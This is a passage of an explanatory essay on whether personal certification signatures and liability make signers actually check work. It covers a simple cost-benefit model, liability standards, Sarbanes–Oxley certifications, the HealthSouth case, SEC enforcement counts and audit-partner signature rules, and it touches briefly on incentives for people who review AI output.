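# Personal certification signatures: whether liability makes signers check the work

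## How a signature is supposed to make someone check

Many legal systems require a named person to sign a statement that a piece of work is correct, and penalize that person if the statement is false. Chief executives sign for their companies' accounts, engineers seal building plans, and doctors countersign certificates that a colleague has filled in. The penalty may be damages, a fine, the loss of a licence or prison. This gives injured people someone to hold responsible, and is also supposed to make the signer look at the work before signing. Whether signers do so depends on what they stand to lose, how likely they are to lose it, and how much effort checking takes.

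### What makes a signature a certification

A certification signature is a named person's signed statement that work is correct, or that someone properly checked it, with a personal penalty for the signer if the statement is false. Most signatures are not statements of this kind. Reed (2000), in *What is a Signature?*, traced how English courts came to judge a signature by whether it proves who signed, that the person meant to sign, and that the person adopts the contents. A person can adopt contents without having read them. In *Goodman v. J. Eban*, which Reed discusses, a majority of the Court of Appeal accepted a rubber stamp on a solicitor's bill because the solicitor meant the stamp to authenticate the bill as his own. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a similar test for electronic signatures, which requires the signer to intend to authenticate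 the document and to meet any formality, such as having a witness, but not to examine the document.

Other signatures have narrower purposes. A manager signs a purchase order to authorise it, a witness signs a will to confirm that somebody else signed it, and a signature on a delivery slip identifies who took the parcel. *The Signature in Law*, a history of the subject, lists many such uses. It also describes a "cautionary" function, in which signing warns people to take care before they commit themselves, and a matching "protective" function, in which the recipient can assume that the signer gave the contents full attention. With a certification signature, the signer can be penalised if that assumption is wrong.

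### Four routes from signing to checking

A certification signature might make signers check the work because they fear a penalty, can no longer plead ignorance, have a professional reputation to protect, or can refuse to sign.

American securities law provides an example of the penalty. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* (section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933) lets buyers of a security sue everyone who signed the registration statement if it contained a material untruth. A company files this document before it sells securities to the public. The damages are broadly the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, minus what the security turned out to be worth. With some exceptions, each signer can be liable for the whole sum.

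The excuse of ignorance matters most in large organisations, where a senior person can often truthfully say that nobody told them about the problem. A certificate weakens that excuse because the signer has stated in writing that the work is right or that they looked at it. But organisations can restore the excuse. *Compliance Gatekeepers*, a study of the outside experts who advise companies on compliance, argues that executives who hire them are buying plausible deniability with shareholders' money.

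Concern for reputation should make signers check the work even where nobody sues, since an accountant or engineer known for approving bad work ought to lose clients. But the client who chooses and pays the signer often needs their own work approved, and may prefer a lenient signer. Leniency can therefore help a signer's reputation with clients while hurting it with the public. *Compliance Gatekeepers* describes outside experts who do well by raising expectations of what they will catch while going easy on the companies that pay them.

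The power to refuse lets a signer act on an error they find. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. A signer fits that description only if the work cannot go ahead without the signature. Under Section 11, a person escapes liability if they resign or refuse to act before the document takes effect and tell the company and the regulator in writing that they will not be responsible for it. Many reviewers have much less power. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with software written by AI, warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check or has no authority to stop the work.

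### The checking condition

Suppose that the signer pays whenever someone traces a missed error to them, however careful they were. Let q be the chance that the work contains a serious error, d the chance that a check finds it, a the chance that a missed error is traced to the signer, L the signer's loss when that happens, and c the cost of the check. A signer who does not check expects to lose q × a × L. A signer who checks pays c, and expects to lose q × (1 − d) × a × L on the errors that the check misses. The signer therefore gains by checking when

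q × d × a × L > c

L includes damages, fines and lost clients. Putting a name on the document raises a. The value of d depends on the signer's power to refuse, because finding an error doesn't reduce the signer's losses if they can neither correct the work nor stop it.

Suppose two documents in a hundred contain a serious error (q = 0.02), a check finds 70% of those errors (d = 0.7), and the signer is held responsible for one missed error in ten (a = 0.1), losing $500,000 each time (L). A check then saves the signer an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $700. It costs $300, so the signer should check.

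If only one missed error in a hundred comes back to the signer, a falls to 0.01 and the same check is worth $70. A signer who cares only about money stops checking. The same happens if a stays at 0.1 but the work improves until only two documents in a thousand contain an error (q = 0.002), because the check is again worth $70. Lax enforcement and good work both weaken the signer's financial incentive to check, but lax enforcement is far more dangerous to the public. With the other numbers fixed, checking stops paying once q drops below about 0.86% or a below about 4.3%.

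Recent models of people who review AI output have much the same structure. In *Queue & AI* (2026), review effort rises with the perceived risk of an error and the harm from missing one, and falls as the reviewer's time becomes scarcer. Time is scarce because each minute spent on one item delays the whole queue, so c can be much larger than the signer's hourly rate suggests. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the chance of detecting an error depends on how much effort the worker chooses to put in. A signer in that position decides how hard to check as well as whether to check, and the single check in the example stands in for a range of possible ones.

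As q falls, penalties become less likely to keep people attentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a version of this result for pay. In its model, workers can correct an AI system's output or pass it on. If workers are risk-neutral and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. Under any rule that rewards only observed accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. Penalties must also grow as errors become rarer. In the invented example, after a tenfold improvement in the work, L must exceed about $2.1 million for the $300 check to be worthwhile again, and many signers do not have $2.1 million to lose. Insurance, or an employer's promise to cover the damages, lowers L further.

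Signers act on their belief about q, which may be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in an all-or-nothing way, switching near the point where checking broke even. When told a rate that was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is not evidence about people, but it shows how a mistaken belief about q can undo an incentive that would otherwise work. Forming a correct belief also takes effort. By the formula Lijo uses, a signer who wanted 95% confidence that q was below the 0.86% threshold would need about 350 consecutive audited documents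 with no errors.

### How the liability standard changes the sum

The liability standard is what an accuser must prove against the signer. Under strict liability, which is the case the checking condition describes, the accuser must prove only that the error existed. Under negligence, the accuser must prove that the signer failed to take reasonable care. Under a knowledge standard, the accuser must prove that the signer knew of the error.

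A check is worth more to the signer under a negligence standard than under strict liability. A signer who has taken reasonable care pays nothing even for an error the check missed, so checking removes the whole exposure, q × a × L, rather than only the part from errors it finds. In the invented example, the check is worth $1,000 under negligence and $700 under strict liability. Under a knowledge standard it is worth nothing, because a signer who has not checked does not know of the error and so is not liable.

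| What the $300 check is worth to the signer | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $700 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Tracing falls to a = 0.01 | $70 | $100 | $0 |
| Errors fall to q = 0.002 | $70 | $100 | $0 |

The advantage of negligence depends on whether a court can tell that the signer took care. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, point out that no negligence rule can govern mental effort that nobody can observe. Section 11 deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the signer. To escape liability, the signer must prove that they made a reasonable investigation, judged by the care of a prudent person managing their own property, and that they honestly and reasonably believed the statements were true. The company issuing the securities has no such defence. For passages written on another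 expert's authority, the signer need only show that they had no reasonable ground to believe, and did not believe, that the passages were untrue. A rule like this rewards checking that leaves a record, so if a thick file satisfies the court, a signer may put more work into the file than into finding errors.

*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* proposed to abolish that defence for the banks, accountants and other professionals who vouch for a securities issue. They would be strictly liable for damages that the issuer pays for securities fraud, but could cap their share at a percentage agreed and disclosed in advance. Courts would not have to decide whether they had been careful. But strict liability does not correct misplaced trust. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, full liability gives an unbiased user of an AI system the right incentive, but a user with automation bias (the tendency to accept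 a machine's output without enough checking) still makes too little effort. Shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can then improve the outcome, in some conditions by leading the user to make more effort.

Under a knowledge standard, checking can leave the signer worse off. It costs $300, and if it reveals an error, the signer must correct the work, refuse to sign, or sign with the knowledge that creates liability. Courts partly address this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces, a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this could count as knowledge of the patent. Under its test, a person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid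 learning it. Indifference to a known risk was not enough. The case concerned patents, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the same test might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

Those conditions often don't cover a signer who simply does not read. If 2% of the documents in a stack are wrong, someone who signs them all unread has no reason to think an error in any one of them highly probable, and has taken no step to avoid finding it. The False Claims Act, which covers false claims for US government money, is broader. Its definition of "knowingly" in the U.S. Code (2010) includes reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate ignorance, and requires no proof of intent to defraud. The Eleventh Circuit's *False Claims Act* instruction gives jurors the same definition. Routinely signing without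 reading is much riskier under that wording.

The wording of the certification also matters. A signer who certifies that the figures are correct may not know that they are wrong, but one who certifies "I have reviewed these figures" without reviewing them knows that the statement is false, even if the figures are correct.

### What would count as evidence of checking

A signature step is poor evidence that anyone checks the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this point about AI-written code, noting that the large volume passing through human approval doesn't show how deeply people review, how many defects escape, or whether the approval step ever changed a verdict. Better evidence is the time signers spend, the corrections they make, their refusals to sign, and the errors that others find later.

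The time a signer spends on a document is most informative when it is very short. A signer who spends ten seconds on a long document has not checked it, but even an hour may have been spent on the wrong pages. Corrections are more direct evidence of checking, but their number depends on the quality of the work. In the invented example, a signer who checks every document would catch about 14 errors per thousand documents at first, and between one and two per thousand after the tenfold improvement, while being just as diligent. Refusals show that the signer is really able to refuse. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret, because the people who prepare the work may fix it beforehand for fear of a refusal, or may have learned that the signer never refuses.

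Errors found later are the closest measure of what the public cares about, provided that someone looks for them consistently. Lawsuits and complaints are inadequate measures because they include only the errors that somebody noticed and pursued. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work, in which an independent examiner applies the same test to every item without knowing how it was produced. This gives an error rate, but the rate doesn't show whether the signer checked the work unless the auditor also knows how many errors it contained before it reached the signer, for instance because someone planted them.

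For the same reason, a fall in errors after a signature rule comes in does not prove that the signature caused it. In Lijo's model, a worker stops checking once errors in the draft become rare enough, and from then on every error in the draft escapes. In the invented example, the signer checks at q = 0.02, and 6 documents in a thousand still go out with an error. At q = 0.002 the signer no longer checks, but only 2 in a thousand go out with an error, which is two thirds fewer.

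Better software, better training or other rules introduced in the same reform could produce that improvement in the drafts. The signature might also improve the work without the signer checking it, if the people who prepare it take more care once a named superior is answerable for it, or if signers turn away the riskiest jobs. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs comparable work that did not require the signature, and records of both what signers did and how the work turned out.

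## Chief executives and finance chiefs under Sarbanes–Oxley

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must certify the annual and quarterly reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created this duty in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act requires two certificates. Section 302 requires the officer to state that they have reviewed the report, and section 906 carries the prison sentence of up to 20 years. Popular summaries often confuse the two and suggest that an officer could go to prison for 20 years for signing a report without reading it.

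### What the officers sign under section 302

The SEC put section 302 into effect through Rule 13a-14. As first adopted in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule required each officer to state that:

1. the officer has reviewed the report;
2. based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading;
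3. based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects;
4. the certifying officers are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", have designed them so that material information reaches the officers, have evaluated them within the 90 days before filing, and have put their conclusions in the report;
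5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in internal controls, and about any fraud, however small, by management or by employees with a significant role in those controls;
6. they have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

Roughly speaking, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The SEC revised the details of the certification in 2003, and the officers now also take responsibility for internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts reliable.

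In the SEC's view, the statement about fair presentation covers the choice of suitable accounting policies and any extra disclosure investors need for an accurate picture, as well as compliance with generally accepted accounting principles. An officer therefore can't defend a misleading report just by showing that each entry followed those principles.

Officers may not change the wording of the certificate, even trivially. They also may not have someone else sign it under a power of attorney, according to Rule 13a-14, as reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quarterly reports on Form 10–Q* (2013). The SEC described the burden of the certificate as "reading and thinking critically" about each report, and estimated that this would take five extra hours per company for the annual reports of foreign companies. This was an estimate for the government's paperwork statistics, not a measurement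 of what officers do. Five hours is enough to read a long report carefully but not to test the figures in it.

### What section 906 adds

The section 906 certificate is much shorter. In it, the two officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", with the same knowledge, the maximum penalties rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define the difference between the two offences.

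Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but a willful violation can still be prosecuted under the Exchange Act, because Sarbanes–Oxley treats a violation of any of its provisions as a violation of that act. The SEC (2003) pointed out that an officer who willfully failed to submit a section 906 certificate, which it called a "separate and distinct" requirement from section 302, could be prosecuted the same way. The SEC can also bring a civil action against an officer who signs a false section 302 certificate, under the provisions that require companies to file accurate reports. If the false certificate was part of a fraud, both the SEC and private investors can sue under section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, the general ban on securities fraud.

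The section 906 certificate is weaker in civil lawsuits than the section 302 certificate. Section 302 requires a certificate "in" the report, while section 906 requires one to "accompany" it. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2003), the SEC relied on this difference to let companies "furnish" the section 906 certificate instead of filing it. A furnished certificate does not expose the signer to the special liability for false statements in filed documents. It also does not automatically become part of a registration statement, where section 11 of the Securities Act would apply. The SEC required the certificates to be public, despite a commenter's objection that plaintiffs would use them to create liability that did not otherwise exist. It also required companies to keep the signed originals for five years, partly to preserve evidence for prosecutors.

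| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the officer claim to have reviewed the report? | Yes | No |
| Is the accuracy statement limited to what the officer knows? | Yes | No, but the penalty applies only to an officer who knew that the report fell short |
| Does the officer vouch for the company's controls? | Yes | No |
| Which reports need it? | Annual and quarterly reports, and amendments to them | Periodic reports that contain financial statements |
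| How do the officers sign? | Each signs a separate certificate | One joint statement is enough |
| What is the main penalty? | Civil action by the SEC, and private suits for fraud | Up to $1 million and 10 years for knowing violations, up to $5 million and 20 years for willful ones |

### What the knowledge qualifier excuses

Congress, not the SEC, wrote the words "based on the officer's knowledge" into section 302, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*. The words apply only to the certificate's two statements about accuracy. An officer who honestly believes a false report has told the truth in both. If the certificate contained only those statements, the officer would be held to a knowledge standard and would have no financial reason to check the report.

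The remaining statements aren't qualified by the officer's knowledge, so an officer who signs without having reviewed the report makes a false statement. Officers who say they didn't know about a fraud will find the statement about controls harder to defend, because in it they accept responsibility for a system that brings material information to them. If a large fraud went on for years without the chief executive learning of it, an accuser can ask whether any such system existed. But the officers' ignorance doesn't prove that the statement was false, because determined subordinates may have evaded reasonable controls.

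The penalty clause of section 906 requires that the officer knew the report was defective, although the certificate itself has no knowledge qualifier and so looks stricter than the section 302 certificate. Suppose an officer signs both certificates without opening a report that turns out to be wrong. The officer has lied about reviewing the report, but that lie is in the section 302 certificate, which has no prison sentence of its own. To convict under section 906, prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew the report was defective, or persuade a court that the officer had deliberately avoided finding out. The harshest penalty in the Act therefore gives officers who are unaware of a defect no direct reason to check the report.

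### How a company produces the certificate

The SEC let each company design its own procedures. It did not ask chief executives to check the accounts personally, which would be impossible at a company with hundreds of subsidiaries. It recommended a committee, now usually called a disclosure committee, to consider which information is material and decide in good time what the company has to disclose. The committee reports to the senior officers, who remain responsible for the controls.

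In a typical large company, staff in each division close their books at the end of the quarter and send the figures to head office, which combines them and drafts the report. Division heads and controllers (the senior accountants in each unit) then sign sub-certifications, which state that their figures are right and that they have passed on any problems they know of. The disclosure committee reviews the draft and the sub-certifications, follows up on exceptions and briefs the chief executive and the finance chief. The two officers discuss the report with the auditors and the audit committee, then sign, which is the only step they can't delegate. Practice varies because the SEC prescribed no particular method.

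There is a good case that sub-certification spreads checking. A division's controller knows which customers are slow to pay and which contract is in dispute, so the controller can find more problems than the chief executive, with less effort. Being asked to sign also gives the controller a chance to raise doubts, and makes it awkward to claim later that nobody asked. Sub-certification is also a natural way to meet the requirement that material information reach the certifying officers.

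Sub-certification, in which subordinates sign assurances to the certifying officers, can also protect those officers without making anyone check the work. Rule 13a-14 applies to the principal executive and financial officers, not to the subordinates. A controller who signs carelessly risks displeasing an employer who may have preferred the optimistic figure. Sub-certifiers can also add their own knowledge qualifiers. If everyone certifies only that they know of no error, a file of a hundred signatures may contain no claim by anyone to have checked anything. The chief executive can still point to the file as proof of honest belief.

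Even honest sub-certification may replace the senior officer's check instead of adding to it. In the previous section's invented example, 2% of documents contain a serious error and a check finds 70% of those errors. If subordinates check everything first, only 0.6% of documents still contain an error when they reach the senior signer. A second check is then worth $210 to that signer but costs $300, so the signer stops checking. The final error rate is 0.6%, the same as when the senior signer checked alone.

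If the subordinates are better placed to find errors and catch 90% of them, only two of the 20 errors per thousand go out, and sub-certification has made the work safer even though the senior signer no longer checks it. If the subordinates sign without checking and the senior signer believes they checked, all 20 go out. These figures assume strict liability. An officer who is protected by not knowing about an error has even less reason to check.

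The effect of sub-certification depends on whether the lower-level signers actually check the work before they sign. It would help to know how often they report an exception or refuse to sign, and how often a draft changes as a result, but outsiders cannot count this from public filings because companies file only the certificates of the two top officers. The wording of the sub-certification is a rough guide. A controller who writes "I compared these balances with the bank statements" has described a check that someone else can verify, while one who writes only that they know of no material misstatement has not described any check.

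### Richard Scrushy's claim of ignorance

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama, and ran it while its staff inflated earnings by billions of dollars. He was the first chief executive to stand trial on charges of false certification under Sarbanes–Oxley. Five former finance chiefs of the company had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified for the prosecution, and jurors heard conversations that one of them, William Owens, had secretly recorded for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had run the fraud, hidden it from him, and were blaming him in the hope of lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

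Scrushy's acquittal means only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt, so it doesn't establish that he was ignorant of the fraud. His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew when he signed. For that they depended on witnesses who had themselves committed the fraud. Prosecutors are likely to face the same difficulty with any senior signer, since the people who can say what the signer knew are often the people who prepared the false figures.

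Section 906 contributed to at least one conviction at HealthSouth. Weston Smith, another of the finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, but he admitted that he knew of the fraud. Scrushy's claim of ignorance later failed in a civil suit on behalf of the company, where the standard of proof was lower and a judge decided the facts. In 2009 the judge found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The claim against him concerned the fraud itself, so he would have faced it even if he had never signed a certificate.

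HealthSouth also shows how sub-certification can fail. The finance chiefs and accounting staff who would have vouched for the figures to the chief executive were falsifying them. More signatures from them would have strengthened Scrushy's defence without making the accounts more accurate.

### How often the SEC uses the certificates

Criminal trials of officers are rare, so most of the threat to a careless signer would have to come from the SEC. Marc Steinberg, a securities lawyer at Southern Methodist University, and A.B. Steinberg studied the SEC's enforcement of Rule 13a-14, the certification rule. *Unflexed Muscle*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions alleging that a chief executive or finance chief had violated the rule. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 and 583 in fiscal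 year 2024. Even if all the certification cases had fallen in those two years, they would have made up less than 2% of the total.

The kinds of cases the SEC brings weaken the threat further. In more than two decades, it had never brought a case based solely on an officer's negligence in certifying, and apparently only one based solely on a knowingly false certificate. Otherwise it added the certification charge to a claim of fraud or aiding fraud. Many officers settled certification charges that alleged only negligence, but when an officer refused to settle, the SEC went to court with a fraud claim. Most defendants ran small companies.

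An officer at a large company who signs carelessly but takes no part in any fraud has therefore had almost no chance of being penalized for the certificate alone. That chance is the a in the checking condition. The Steinbergs call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice and describe negligent certification as "low hanging fruit". Their counts establish how rare the cases are, but are weaker evidence of the reason. The SEC may see little point in a separate certification case when a fraud charge would bring heavier penalties.

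Negligence may also be harder to prove than the Steinbergs suggest. An officer who carelessly believed a false report can still have truthfully certified that it was accurate to the best of their knowledge. A pure negligence case would have to rest largely on the certification's statements about reviewing the report and maintaining controls, and the SEC would need evidence of what the officer did in the days before signing. Knowledge is easier to prove at a small company, where the chief executive often works closely with the books. That might partly explain the tilt towards small companies, although the Steinbergs see it as part of a general reluctance to hold executives of the largest companies responsible.

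The figures also leave out false certificates that were never discovered. Careful checking by every officer cannot explain the low number of cases, because the SEC continues to find frauds in which officers certified false reports. The certification charge is added to the other charges in those cases.

### The sworn statements of 2002

A rarely used penalty may still change how companies prepare their reports. Such an effect might be visible in the summer of 2002, when the SEC imposed a version of certification shortly before Congress did. On 27 June it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenues above $1.2 billion to swear, in words it prescribed, that their recent annual and quarterly reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of these companies was 14 August.

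*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that more than 95% of the companies with the August deadline certified in time. The rest were bankrupt or already had well-publicised accounting problems. The order therefore did not lead any apparently healthy company to admit that its accounts were wrong. It also did not prevent false statements. HealthSouth's officers swore to their accounts that August, seven months before the company's fraud became public.

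Investors seem to have learned little from the certifications. Bhattacharya and colleagues (2002), whose results Hirtle reports, examined share prices at the 688 companies around the date when each certified or failed to certify. They found no significant change in price in either group, or in trading volume or volatility. They concluded that certification was a "non-event", most likely because investors could already tell which companies had transparent accounts. Griffin and Lont (2005) also found no significant gains or losses, although prices became more volatile around certification.

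Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied banks separately. Outsiders may find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge, because the value of its loans depends on private information about borrowers and because it can change its trading positions quickly. The order covered 44 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), all of which certified. Hirtle dropped four that were not typical banks and studied the other 40. She predicted each bank's share return from how its shares normally moved with an index of bank shares, and treated any difference between the actual and predicted return as abnormal.

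Neither the SEC's first public mention of the plan nor the order itself moved the banks' shares significantly. On the day a bank certified, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than predicted, which was not statistically significant either. But when Hirtle split the banks by date, those that certified at least five days before the deadline showed gains of 0.8% to 1%. The first two, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on 31 July. Banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors inferred that they too would be able to sign. Hirtle estimated the total effect at 0.85% to 1% by adding the gains on 31 July to those on each bank's own certification day.

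She tested this result in several ways. Many banks had filed a quarterly report on the day they certified, so the market might have been reacting to the report. But the 15 banks that filed on a different day gained at least as much. The 25 next largest bank holding companies, which the order did not cover, showed no significant gain on the same dates, so general good news about banks is a less likely explanation.

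The result is open to doubt because much of the total comes from a single day, 31 July, whose importance emerged from the data. The comparison banks were also much smaller, with average assets of about $10 billion against $85 billion for the certifying banks, so news that affected only large banks could have helped the certifying group alone. Hirtle partly answered this concern by showing that the smaller banks covered by the order gained too.

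Even if the gain was real, it measures what investors believed. Shares could have risen, even if no bank officer had checked anything, because investors had feared that some banks would be unable to sign and were relieved when the first ones did. The order also mostly concerned reports that companies had already prepared. Hirtle found preliminary evidence of a longer-lasting change, as analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings diverged less in the year after certification. Better-prepared accounts might explain this, but forecasts also converge when business becomes more predictable.

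### Whether the accounts improved

Company accounts are better evidence than share prices. Earnings include accruals, such as an allowance for bad debts, which rest on judgement about money that has not yet changed hands. Managers can use accruals to shift profit from one quarter to another. Researchers estimate the accruals they would expect given a company's business and performance, and treat large departures in either direction as a sign of manipulation. Quarterly reports are useful for this because auditors review them without a full audit, so more depends on the officers' care.

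After officers began to certify quarterly reports under Sarbanes–Oxley, these abnormal accruals shrank at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before the Act. By the same measure, reporting quality worsened at companies that had managed earnings very little. The improvement in the first group is consistent with certification restraining manipulation. But companies with an unusually high or low value in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next, even without a new law. That tendency could explain the improvement, and it also fits the decline in the second group well, which is hard to attribute to a rule meant to make officers more careful.

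Any study that compares accounts before and after 2002 also has to separate the effect of certification from the effects of other changes. Sarbanes–Oxley created a new regulator for auditors and restricted the non-audit services they could sell to audit clients. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had collapsed. Directors, prosecutors and journalists were looking harder at company accounts, so a finance chief had good reason to be cautious that year even without a certificate to sign.

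The internal control rules took effect later, which helps a little in separating their effects from those of certification. In 2003 the SEC gave larger companies until fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004 to publish an assessment of their internal control over financial reporting, together with an auditor's opinion on it. Smaller companies had until April 2005. A change in the accounts between late 2002 and early 2004 therefore came before those assessments, but not before the audit reforms or the change in climate. Companies were also already preparing for the assessments during that period.

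A cleaner comparison would need similar companies whose officers did not have to certify. Companies below the June order's $1.2 billion threshold could have served, but section 302 extended certification to them from 29 August 2002, about two months later. Hirtle could compare share prices over that period, but it was far too short to compare the quality of accounts, which companies report only once a quarter.

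### How a rare penalty could still work

One defence of the certificates is that the penalty is large enough to influence signers even if it is unlikely. In the invented example, with a loss of $500,000, a check costing $300 was worthwhile only if the chance of tracing a missed error to the signer exceeded about 4.3%. If the loss is instead the $5 million maximum fine under section 906, that chance need only exceed about 0.43%, and most officers would fear prison even more than the fine. This reasonably explains why an officer who knows about an error would refuse to sign. It works less well for an officer who honestly doesn't know, because section 906 doesn't apply to them.

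A more plausible defence of certification is that it creates a routine. To make the statements about controls, the officers need a process for gathering and evaluating information, and the company must run it every quarter whether or not the SEC ever sues anyone. Staff record who supplied each figure. A controller who would never have telephoned the chief executive about a doubtful contract may mention it in answer to a question on a form. Errors could therefore fall even if the chief executive still only skims the report.

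Existing studies offer limited support for the idea that certification made executives check the work. The narrower spread of analysts' forecasts for banks and the fall in abnormal accruals at the most aggressive companies are both consistent with it, but each has a ready alternative explanation. Records from before and after 2002 of what disclosure committees and controllers corrected before filing would be much more informative. If corrections rose when certification began, and rose most in the parts of the company where managers had to sub-certify, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the general climate.

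### Changes proposed in 2026

The certification rules have been stable. Rule 15d-14 is nearly identical to Rule 13a-14 but applies to companies that report under a different section of the Exchange Act. It was last amended in 2018, according to *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations (current to 6 August 2026). However, two proposals from 2026 would change how often officers sign and who else examines the controls they vouch for.

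In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports a year (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Officers would have to supply both certificates with the new form, as they do with quarterly reports now, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*. If a company chose this option, its officers would certify two regular reports a year, including the annual one, instead of four. They might examine each report more closely, but an error could also go longer before anyone had to vouch for the figures.

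The SEC has also proposed raising the threshold for full disclosure requirements from $700 million to $2 billion. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). These companies would not need an auditor's opinion on their internal control over financial reporting. Their officers would still certify that they maintain such controls, but at companies that lose the audit requirement, nobody outside the company would routinely test whether that was true. In November 2026 both proposals were still pending, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027.

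## Audit partners who sign in their own name

An outside accounting firm audits the accounts that a company's officers have certified. One of the firm's partners, the engagement partner, leads the audit and is responsible for the opinion on the accounts. In Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, audit reports used to carry only the firm's signature, so investors often did not know who had led the work. All three countries now require firms to disclose the partner's name, and Britain and the Netherlands also require the partner's personal signature.

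These reforms isolate the effect of a signature better than most. Sarbanes–Oxley introduced officers' certificates together with many other changes to company accounting. When a country starts to require an audit partner's name, the audit is already compulsory, professional standards already prescribe the work, and the firm is already liable for doing it badly, so the reform adds only one person's name. In the checking condition, it should leave the error rate (q) and the cost of a check (c) roughly unchanged. It should raise the chance that someone traces a missed error to the signer (a), and perhaps L, because a named partner has a public reputation to lose.

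### The British and Dutch signature rules

Britain introduced personal signatures to comply with a 2006 European Union directive. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, when the auditor is a firm, the "senior statutory auditor" must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. The 1985 Act had required the report to state only the firm's name, according to the official explanatory note to *Companies Act 2006, Section 503*. Published copies must also name the partner, unless the company reasonably believes that this would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation.

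Under the Act, signing does not expose the partner to any civil liability they would not otherwise face. The signature mainly shows the public whom to blame, so it is a certification signature only in a weak sense.

The Netherlands had no tradition of partners signing personally. It began requiring them to do so at least two years before Britain did, according to Liu (2017) in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*. Researchers could therefore compare Dutch companies with British ones whose audit partners did not yet have to sign.

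### The American rule without a signature

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Sarbanes–Oxley created, originally considered requiring a signature too. The PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants* describes how the board scaled back the plan. In 2009 the board consulted on having partners sign the audit report, and in 2011 it proposed printing the partner's name there without a signature. In 2015 it moved the name to a separate document, Form AP.

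The final requirement, Rule 3211, applies to audit reports issued from 31 January 2017 and is described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). The firm must file Form AP, which gives the full name and an identification number of the partner who led the audit, normally within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. Naming the partner in the audit report itself is optional. An authorised partner or officer of the firm signs Form AP, but the signer need not have led the audit. The signer vouches only for the form, and only to the best of their knowledge.

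*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019) describes the dispute behind this retreat. Accounting firms warned that naming partners in the audit report could expose them to lawsuits under section 11 of the Securities Act, but were much less worried about a separate form. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, objected that a separate form would be less transparent. The PCAOB had originally expected "the act of signing itself" to make partners feel more accountable, but the final rule does not require them to sign. The American studies therefore test the effect of publishing a partner's name, not of signing.

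### What the measures of audit quality can show

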